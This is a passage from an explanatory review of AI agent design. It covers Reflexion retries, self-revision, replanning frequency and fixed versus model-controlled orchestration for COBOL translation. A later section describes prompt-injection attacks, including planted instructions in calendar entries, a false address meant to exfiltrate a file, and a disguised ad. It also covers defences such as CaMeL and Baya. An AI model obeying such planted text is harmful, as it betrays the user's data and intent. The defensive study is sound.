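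They also tried to improve the notes. A program searched each failed run for repeated actions and actions that produced the response "Nothing happens", then added them to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. Part of this rise was automatic, since the new prompt also repeated the task and told the model to name the exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 games, only one more than with no memory. On four programming problems with repetitive notes, the same method led the agent to solve one more problem but fail another that it had previously solved.

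A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes but still solved only two of the 16 games. It also made a new kind of mistake. In one game, it wrote its notes as numbered plans and then entered lines from these plans as moves, which the game didn't recognize.

The logs also help explain the WebShop result. In more than half of the notes from runs that got stuck there, the agent described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the item had failed to meet. The agent knew only that it had failed, and these notes gave it no further information.

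### Notes compared with another try

Extra attempts alone can raise success, so a fair test of Reflexion has to compare it with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but no notes. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three recent small models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of short tasks on simple web pages. Both agents shared the first attempt. If it failed, each had up to five more, and the benchmark signaled when an attempt succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

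| Model | MiniWoB, no notes | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, no notes | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to be chance, so its original failure on WebShop was not a fixed limit of the method. But Reflexion lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's score on the same requests, so a designer would have to test each model separately.

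Bai and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld and HotpotQA experiments with GPT-4o-mini. On HotpotQA, retries raised accuracy from 36% to 50% without notes and to 49% with them. The gain without notes contradicts the earlier report that plain retries fixed nothing. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 102 of the 134 games with notes and 100 without.

The two agents solved almost the same number of ALFWorld games, but the agent with notes solved 15 that the other failed and failed 13 that the other solved. A note directs every later attempt towards one explanation of the failure. This saves time if the explanation is right, but if it is wrong, it may keep the agent from finding another route by chance. In one WebShop task, an agent without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt, while the agent with notes followed its first diagnosis through all six attempts.

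This suggests using the notes only some of the time. When the harness hid them before a quarter of the retries, chosen at random, the ALFWorld agent solved 81.3% of the games, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them. Bai and colleagues also built VEX², a method in which the model lists several possible approaches after a failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case, an agent had failed to buy the right foundation make-up, although it had selected the correct shade. The model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² solved more tasks than plain retries in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

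Methods that make the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, counted the tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash used with several designs. On HotpotQA, a single ReAct run was right 38.3% of the time. Reflexion reached 46.0% with 5.1 times as many tokens, and a vote among three independent ReAct runs reached 44.4% with 3.0 times as many. The Reflexion runs that used the most tokens had almost always made all seven attempts and still failed.

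On FEVER, Reflexion reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for ReAct and 63.3% for the vote. But the harness again stopped as soon as the answer was right, and FEVER has only three possible verdicts. An agent that has tried two wrong verdicts can find the right one by elimination, without understanding the evidence any better. Simhadri acknowledges that accuracy and cost would both be worse in real use, where nobody can tell the agent when to stop.

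Reflexion also seems to add less to reasoning models, which already check their work before they answer. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran eight models with ReAct and with Reflexion on nine kinds of task. Most scores were higher with Reflexion. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 83.6% to 96.4% on ALFWorld and from 43.6% to 54.5% on HotpotQA. But the stronger reasoning models usually stopped improving after one or two reflections, and the other models after four or five. Zhou and colleagues did not give ReAct the same amount of computing, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the reflections.

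### Feedback that names the error

The agents in most of these tests learned only that they had failed. A more detailed report gives the model something specific to fix. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models wrote programs for large optimisation problems, such as cutting pieces to order from as little stock as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits the problem into parts, finish within 60 seconds, and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate copy of GPT-6 Astra read the code to check that it used the prescribed method.

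Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. In one condition, the model then started again from the original task. In the other, it read the failed code, the output and any objection from the judge, wrote advice for the next attempt, and tried again with both the advice and the old code. With this reflection, the first retry solved 94 of the 119 problems (79%), compared with 67 (56%) without it. After ten attempts, the difference had shrunk to seven problems out of 972, so reflection mostly helped the model succeed sooner.

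The content of the feedback made a large difference. When the judge rejected the method, the objection described the defect, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the result was not good enough, the feedback was only that it had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

In one of the cutting problems, Claude Sonnet 5 found an optimal solution that used 87 pieces of stock. Its program declared the solution optimal after comparing only the cutting patterns it had generated so far. The judge rejected this claim because the program had not ruled out better solutions with other patterns. With reflection, the model added the missing comparison on its second attempt and again returned 87 pieces, this time with a valid proof. Without reflection, it repeated the mistake in all ten attempts. More independent attempts don't help much when the model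 makes the same choice each time.

That one model accounts for much of the overall result. If the unproven claims of optimality had counted as correct, reflection's lead after the first retry would have fallen from 27 problems to eight. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly results that missed the target, solved 75 of its 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without. Reflection also used more tokens for nine of the 11 models with comparable counts. In the retries with reflection, the models received their old code as well as the advice, so Cheng and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

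Studies of ordinary programming problems suggest that a model has to be fairly capable to use such feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair, guided by error messages, with five independent solutions. Repair did at least as well for all but the smallest of the four models and used 11 to 54% fewer tokens. The two methods also used different amounts of randomness in generating code, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models did better with fresh attempts than with repair, and that giving models below 7 billion parameters the results of running their code made them perform worse.

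### Revision without outside feedback

Often no test or judge is available, and the model can only look at its own answer again. It may then fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

where *A* is the accuracy before revision, *R* is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. When a harness retries only answers it knows to be wrong, *H* is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

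Zhang measured these rates in 29 open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, started with 79.5% accuracy on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. It fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by

0.205 × 48.1 − 0.795 × 4.2 ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

With the same two rates, revision would stop helping a model that started at about 92% accuracy, because it would have so few wrong answers to fix. Revision therefore helps a reliable model only if it very rarely spoils a correct answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, and revision fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. Many of its reasoning texts had reached a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases.

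Even when revision helps, using the same computing power differently might help more. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared several methods with a simple baseline of answering the question several times independently and keeping the most common answer. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and let each method generate the same number of tokens as the baseline. Methods that made the model rewrite its answers or choose among them did worse than the baseline in all 18 comparisons, although not every difference was statistically significant.

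With Reflexion, the smallest model judged its first answer correct on every question, so it never reflected or retried. When Mirzaei forced the models through three rounds of reflection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 percentage points lower on GSM8K than it did with voting, and 10.1 points lower on harder mathematics.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent answers also worked better than revised ones for reasoning models. They tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and programming problems. Each method produced the same number of solutions. Independent solutions did better even when the revising model received error messages from some of the programming tests.

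Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the length of the text did not explain the gap. Selecting the best solution from the revisions, as the other method did, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The most likely cause is that the models explored less once they had seen an earlier solution. They wrote much shorter reasoning and often returned nearly the same answer. On one problem, the fifth, seventh and eighth programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro were identical, even though the model kept receiving the same error. Because of the shorter reasoning, the revisions also used fewer tokens, so the comparison matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens.

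Other results favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that refining answers in sequence beat independent sampling with the same amount of compute for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) had models write several independent drafts, summarise where they agreed and disagreed, and then write a new answer from the summary. This beat a single long chain of reasoning by 11 percentage points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 9 points on the 2025 edition. The limit in that comparison applied only to text on the path to the final answer, so the other drafts required additional compute. The method also combines revision with independent attempts, which may prevent the lack of exploration that Gu and colleagues observed.

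These disagreements may partly reflect how much a model corrects itself before it answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models without reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own text, while reasoning models had little trouble. Both kinds of model seem to have the ability, however. Qwen3-14B scored 11.7% with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on, but adding "Wait" after the error raised the score with reasoning off to 86.8%.

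Whether revision helps also depends on the kind of error. Simhadri tested a single revision in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed its finished run and could rewrite the answer but not use more tools. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with 1.28 times as many tokens, while a vote among three runs reached 79.2% with more than three times as many. On HotpotQA, the same revision raised accuracy by 0.9 points. A model can redo a faulty calculation from the numbers it already has, but rereading its run will not supply a fact from a page it never found.

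## Planners: how often an agent should make a new plan

A Reflexion agent rethinks its approach after an attempt fails. A planner can also do so during an attempt, by replacing its plan. An agent that rarely replans may keep following a plan that no longer fits the situation, while one that replans constantly may never finish what it starts.

### Three designs on one question

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, use the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" as an example. An agent with a search tool could plan it like this:

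1. Search for Google's number of employees.
2. Search for Instagram's parent company.
3. Search for the number of employees at the company from step 2.
4. Compare the results of steps 1 and 3.

In a plan-first design, often called plan-and-execute, the model writes all four steps before any of them runs, in effect creating a small workflow for a single task. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) does this with three parts. A planner writes the steps, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, such as the name of the parent company. A worker runs the tool calls and fills in the placeholders. A solver then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

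The main risk is that the agent follows a wrong plan to the end. If the second search returns a page about Instagram's founders, the third search still runs with a useless name in its query, and the solver has only Google's figure to work with.

A ReAct agent thinks again before every action, so it can reword the query after a useless search. But it can also change course each time it thinks. An agent comparing employee numbers may switch to revenues after one failed search, then go back to the search that failed. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a related weakness in step-by-step agents, which favour actions that look good at the moment but lead to failure later.

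A plan-when-needed agent follows its plan until there is a reason to replace it. After the useless second search, it would keep Google's figure and write a new plan for the rest of the task. Either a rule in the harness or the model must determine when a new plan is needed, and a poor choice causes the same errors as the other designs. The agent may fail to detect that the page was useless, or discard a plan that was working.

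### What planning first saves and misses

Planning first is much cheaper because the model reads its instructions fewer times. Suppose the instructions, examples and question take up *P* tokens, and each of *k* steps adds *s* tokens. A ReAct agent sends the whole history again at every step, while ReWOO calls the model once to plan and once to answer. If the tools themselves use no language model, their input tokens are roughly

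ReAct: *kP* + *s* × *k*(*k* − 1) / 2

ReWOO: 2*P* + *ks*

With *P* = 1,500 and *s* = 200, a five-step task takes 9,500 tokens with ReAct and 4,000 with ReWOO. A ten-step task takes 24,000 tokens with ReAct and 5,000 with ReWOO.

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on six public question sets, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens overall and was slightly more accurate on every set, by 2.6 percentage points on average. To find out why, they examined 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each design and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per run.

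| Cause of failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that misled or strayed from the question | 76 | 51 |
| Search that found nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of room for text | 18 | 0 |
| Right evidence, wrong final answer | 3 | 11 |
| Faulty or ambiguous question | 17 | 17 |

A bad search result often sent ReAct into a loop. When one tool failed, the agent tried another, and when that failed too, it went back to the first, until it filled its context window. ReWOO avoided these loops but sometimes made plans that relied on information its tools didn't return. For example, it would plan to look up a person on Wikipedia and extract their age from the result, but the result didn't contain the age.

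In another test, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO didn't recover from the failure, but its fixed plan came to an end and the solver could still answer some questions from memory.

Planning first works badly when the agent knows little about its surroundings. In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to put a vase in a safe, but the vase could be in any of more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that cannot look around first has to plan to search all of them, while a step-by-step agent can stop as soon as it finds the vase.

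### When a new plan is worth its cost

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) treat when to plan as a separate decision. At each step *t*, the agent either writes a new plan (*d*ₜ = 1) or keeps the old one (*d*ₜ = 0), and then takes an action.

The benefit of a new plan is its planning advantage:

*A*_plan = expected value of [*V*(*c*ₜ, new plan) − *V*(*c*ₜ, old plan)]

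Here *c*ₜ is everything in the agent's context, and *V* is the reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows the given plan. The expected value is an average over the new plans the model might write. The advantage is usually small just after planning and grows as the old plan goes out of date, a process Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. A general plan, such as controlling the centre of a chessboard, stays useful for longer than an exact sequence of moves, but surprises make any plan go out of date sooner.

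The cost has three parts:

*C*_plan = *C*_tokens + *C*_latency + *C*_noise

Each new plan takes computation to write, and longer plans take more. The agent also loses time while the model plans, which matters for a robot but not in a game that waits for the player. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning gets slower as the history grows, and it uses a separate controller to decide when the agent may replan and how many tokens it may use.

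The third part is instability, the harm that comes from changing plans too often. An agent that switches between goals may walk back and forth without reaching either. The formula is

*C*_noise = *k*_noise × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and *k*_noise is a constant that sets the size of the effect. With a quality of 0.6, planning at every step costs 0.4 × *k*_noise, and planning every four steps costs 0.1 × *k*_noise. An agent with a plan quality of 0.9 could plan at every step for that lower cost. In this model, better planners can afford to replan more often.

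An agent should make a new plan when the planning advantage exceeds the cost. Paglieri and colleagues don't calculate either quantity during a run, and they offer the instability formula as an illustration, without fitting it to data. The formula also overlaps with the planning advantage, which is already negative when the new plan is worse than the old one.

### Planning every few steps

Paglieri and colleagues tested how planning frequency affects performance by having Llama-3.3-70B plan at every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never. They used 100 randomly generated versions of each of two games. In the first, the agent has to reach a target point in a network but sees only the connections near its current position. The second, Crafter, is similar to a simplified Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters, and it can earn rewards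 for 22 achievements.

In both games, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. The table gives the Crafter scores as a share of the maximum reward.

| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| Plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Plans at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and it scored hardly better than never planning. However, the best and worst scores differed by less than one achievement per game, out of a possible 22.

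The network game gives more direct evidence of instability. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent backtracked to the point it had left two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step backtracked most often and succeeded less often than agents that planned at intermediate intervals. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so having a plan helped agents keep going in one direction. The researchers suggest that longer contexts may also have hurt the agents that planned at every step. But the harness kept only the latest plan in the history, so a build-up of old plans cannot explain the result.

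Other models did not always follow the same pattern. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse the more it planned, both in Crafter and in a set of text games. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues think the game was too simple for this model to need plans. In Crafter, Gemini's score dropped sharply when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for reasoning. The best frequency depends on the model and the task, and is sometimes close to zero.

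### Training a model to decide

A fixed planning interval does not depend on what is happening in the game. An agent that plans every four steps may replan while everything is going well, then wait three steps to replan after a monster appears. Paglieri and colleagues tried telling models to plan "only when necessary", but the models struggled to follow such instructions and often either always planned or never planned.

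They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the decision. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter runs by the 70B model. The 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, with the interval varying between runs, and had written its plans in 16 styles. A second copy of the 8B model learned from the same actions with the plans removed. In the second stage, both copies played Crafter and learned from its rewards through reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers also tried reinforcement learning without the first stage.

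| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The agent trained only with reinforcement learning did worse when it was free to plan. It wrote about 10,800 tokens per game, compared with about 500 for the agent that never planned, and scored 0.064 lower. After imitation training, the same freedom raised the score by 0.089. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what a model already does, so it has little good planning to strengthen in a model that has never seen good plans. Yao and colleagues had a similar result with ReAct, which was the worst method for small models until they trained the models on successful runs.

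The fully trained 8B model scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the best result of the untrained 70B model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The difference in score is too small to mean much, and the comparison favours the 8B model because it had been trained on the game and the 70B model had not.

The results don't show how much of the gain came from good timing. The agent that could plan had also learned from the 70B model's written plans, which contain advice about how to play, while the agent that couldn't plan had seen only actions. Paglieri and colleagues did not train an agent that plans at fixed intervals in the same way, and it might have gained nearly as much.

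Some direct evidence about timing comes from a separate model, GPT-5 mini, which judged whether the agent completed its plans and had a good reason for each new one. After both training stages, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as an approaching monster. After imitation alone, it completed 16% and replaced 35% for a good reason. In one run, the trained agent interrupted a task to look for food when its health was low. In another, it planned to make a tool but never checked that the furnace it needed was within reach.

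The learned behaviour also depended on details of the training. When early training runs penalised frequent planning and other unwanted behaviour, agents often learned not to plan at all. In later tests, a penalty on each token of a plan made plans shorter and less frequent but hardly changed the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had by then learned to do much of their planning as part of choosing actions. Written plans still let people direct the agent. It never collected a diamond on its own, but it did so after about 20 attempts with plans written by a person.

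These experiments used small or older models and games that wait for each move. They did not cover office software, websites or tasks where a wrong action is hard to undo.

### Replanning by newer models

Otani and colleagues tested a simpler way to decide when to plan, with four models that included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The model wrote a complete plan, and the harness requested a new one only when a tool call failed or returned nothing. The other agents chose one tool call at a time. The agents answered questions from databases, except in the last row of the table, where they answered up to five HotpotQA questions at once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

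| Question set | GPT-5 mini, full plan | GPT-5 mini, step by step | Gemini 3 Flash, full plan | Gemini 3 Flash, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 90.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 80.4 | 78.2 | 84.5 | 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 77.1 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 70.4 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 57.7 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 51.9 |

GPT-5 mini did about equally well with full plans and working step by step, while Gemini did better with full plans. Working step by step took 1.8 to 4.7 times as many input tokens. Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 percentage points higher step by step on the combined HotpotQA questions, where the answer to one search often determines the next. The other three models had no such gap there, and neither design is best for every model.

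Gemini's losses came with frequent repetition. On the combined questions, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 45.5% of step-by-step runs, compared with 5.9% of runs with full plans. For one question, it had to find out which film director, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. Working step by step, it kept asking about Schlesinger's occupations and eventually repeated a failed search word for word. With a full plan, it turned to Albert after a failure and then tried a more specific search for Schlesinger. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing out all the remaining steps leads the model to reconsider its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easy to retry the last one.

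Their rule works well when failures are obvious. It would miss a search that returns a plausible but wrong answer, the kind of failure that did the most damage in ToolMaze. It would also miss changes that make a plan outdated without causing an action to fail, such as a monster arriving in Crafter.

Newer models are also much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, such as rearranging blocks or delivering packages. A program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Some of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps.

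To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the problems with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle from its structure, but it did nearly as well as before on the four types of problem it never recognised.

In these problems, the model had complete information and nothing unexpected happened, so it never had to decide whether to replan. The results strengthen the case for planning first when an agent knows the situation in advance. Models have also improved at revising plans. In tests from early 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 correctly adjusted its plan to an unexpected event 81.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o. But in those tests the model was told that something had changed, whereas an agent at work often has to notice this for itself.

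### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A fixed plan can also help protect an agent from prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent may read. For example, an email or web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's private files. Models cannot reliably distinguish such text from the user's own instructions. A ReAct agent is especially vulnerable because it reads the planted text just before choosing its next action.

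Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend that an agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email Doe. An instruction that an attacker has put in a calendar entry then cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

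The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds protection for the data. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). For example, if an attacker planted a false email address in some meeting notes, a rule could stop the program from sending a confidential file to that address.

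This protection makes some tasks harder. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results without having seen any, so it needs an exact description of their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that the researchers had to add it, which they considered a modest, one-time job.

Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot see which windows are open. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for situations it might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for tasks with ordinary tools. On 109 tasks chosen for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected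 version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. Achieving the 57% rate in practice would require someone who can tell which of the five attempts worked.

An attacker can also influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, without making it leave the plan. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent may click on it and open the attacker's website.

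Foerster and colleagues also tested a design based on Fides, another protected system. This design calls the planner before every action but hides the tool results from it. On a set of 60 tasks, it solved 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% when the planner wrote the whole plan at once. Calling the planner before every action used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the single plan used 1.88 times as many. Planning more often brought no clear benefit here, probably because the planner learned so little between calls.

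A fixed plan does not always lower success. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Baya, a web agent that writes a program before it opens the website. If the program fails, the model receives a restricted error report with no content from the site, so it can repair the program without reading text that an attacker may have put there.

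| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| ReAct with a browser and programming interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| ReAct with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya completed the most tasks, but took almost four times as long as the ReAct agent with the same kinds of access. It also tests its programs before using them and depends on a detailed list of operations that the researchers prepared by hand for each website, so its higher success rate may not come from the fixed plan. The attack figures cover only attempts to make the agent act outside its task. A seller could still trick Baya into buying a counterfeit product.

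Some requests cannot work with a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email. An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such tasks in WebArena, the benchmark their test comes from, so Baya's score does not reflect this limitation.

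## Translating COBOL programs: fixed order against model-chosen order

In earlier comparisons, the fixed-order version often had other advantages, such as FlowScout's checking steps or the list of operations researchers prepared for Baya. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, tried to remove such differences. Their systems translated programs into Python from COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL programs, but few programmers know how to maintain them.

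Both versions ran in the same harness, ATLAS, with the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. The tools could read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run commands, and record changes with the version-control program Git.

In the fixed version, the model only writes code. The harness applies the code to the files, checks the result and runs the tests, always in that order. Simple conditions, such as whether any file has changed, determine whether a stage runs. If one way of applying an edit fails, the harness tries the next on a fixed list, and it limits the number of retries. In the other version, the model chooses which tools to use and in what order, how to repair a failure, and when to stop. Because the model takes over several decisions at once, the results don't show which matters most.

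### The test suite and four measures

The source programs came from the NIST COBOL85 test suite, which was designed to check whether a COBOL compiler, the software that turns COBOL code into a program a computer can run, follows the language standard. Developers of a COBOL compiler for GCC, a free collection of compilers, used it this way. Lowden (2023), in *gcc cobol status*, counted 8,846 tests in 348 files, covering features such as sorting and different ways of reading files.

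Lwin and Kumar list 382 programs, of which 367 ran. The programs average about 1,200 lines, and each contains many small tests and reports their results. A translation is correct on a test if it produces the same output as the COBOL original, so code can grade it.

A model may write different code each time, so they translated every program repeatedly with each version. They calculated four measures for each program and averaged them over all programs:

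- Computational accuracy is the share of test outputs that match the original's.
- Success rate is the share of runs in which the translation runs without errors and passes every test.
- 5th-percentile accuracy is the level that only the worst 5% of runs fall to or below.
- The average of the worst tenth is the mean accuracy of the worst 10% of runs. Statisticians call it conditional value at risk.

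One version can have higher accuracy while the other has a higher success rate. Suppose each version translates the same program 20 times, and each translation is run on 100 tests. With a fixed order, 17 translations pass every test and three pass 96. With model control, 18 pass every test, one passes 80 and one passes 60.

| Invented example | Fixed order | Model control |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85% | 90% |
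| Mean accuracy | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| 5th percentile (here, the worst run of 20) | 96% | 60% |
| Average of the worst tenth (two runs) | 96% | 70% |

A company that tests each translation and discards the failures would prefer the version that produces perfect runs more often, while one that has to use the result untested would care more about how bad the failures are.

### More perfect translations, worse failures

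The real results have the same pattern, with much smaller differences. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
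| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 96.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 |

Model-chosen order had a success rate 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher than fixed order with all three models. Fixed order scored 0.2 to 1.0 points better on the other measures.

These figures also give a rough idea of how bad the failures were. A successful run has perfect accuracy, so nearly all the lost accuracy comes from failed runs. The share of tests that an average failed run gets wrong is therefore about

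(1 − mean accuracy) / (1 − success rate)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this share is 0.034 / 0.098 ≈ 35% with fixed order and 0.036 / 0.082 ≈ 44% with model control. It rises from 34% to 57% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from 30% to 45% for Grok Code Fast 1. Under model control, fewer translations failed, but those that failed missed more tests.

The extra freedom may have let the models repair programs that were almost right, leaving only the worst failures. Repairs alone would have raised mean accuracy, but it fell slightly. If that fall is real, the extra freedom must also have made some runs worse.

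The largest difference was in cost. For the groups of programs that test arithmetic and sequential files, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 for fixed order. Lwin and Kumar estimate that fixed order was up to 3.5 times cheaper. In the most expensive group, they estimate that each successful translation cost more than $140 with model control and about $40 with fixed order. At two million tokens, $140 is $70 per million, several times what providers charged for these models. The ratio is therefore more believable than the dollar amounts.

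### Whether the same programs fail every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with

consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 90% chance on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to avoid, but the second may fail on any of them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, yet be unacceptable working alone.

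When 15 models each attempted every task five times, even the recent ones showed low consistency. The models usually chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied their order. A fixed workflow removes the variation in order, although the model can still write different text or code at each step.

In the COBOL experiment, most failures seem to have recurred in the same programs. With fixed order, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy averaged 3.4 points short of perfect, and the worst tenth of its runs was only 4.7 points short. If failures had been spread randomly across programs, many more programs would have had a failed run among their worst. An average failed run missed about a third of its tests, so the worst tenth would then have been much further from perfect.

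This limits the value of extra attempts. A company could run the fixed version about three times for the price of one run with model control, but a program that fails almost every time would probably fail again.

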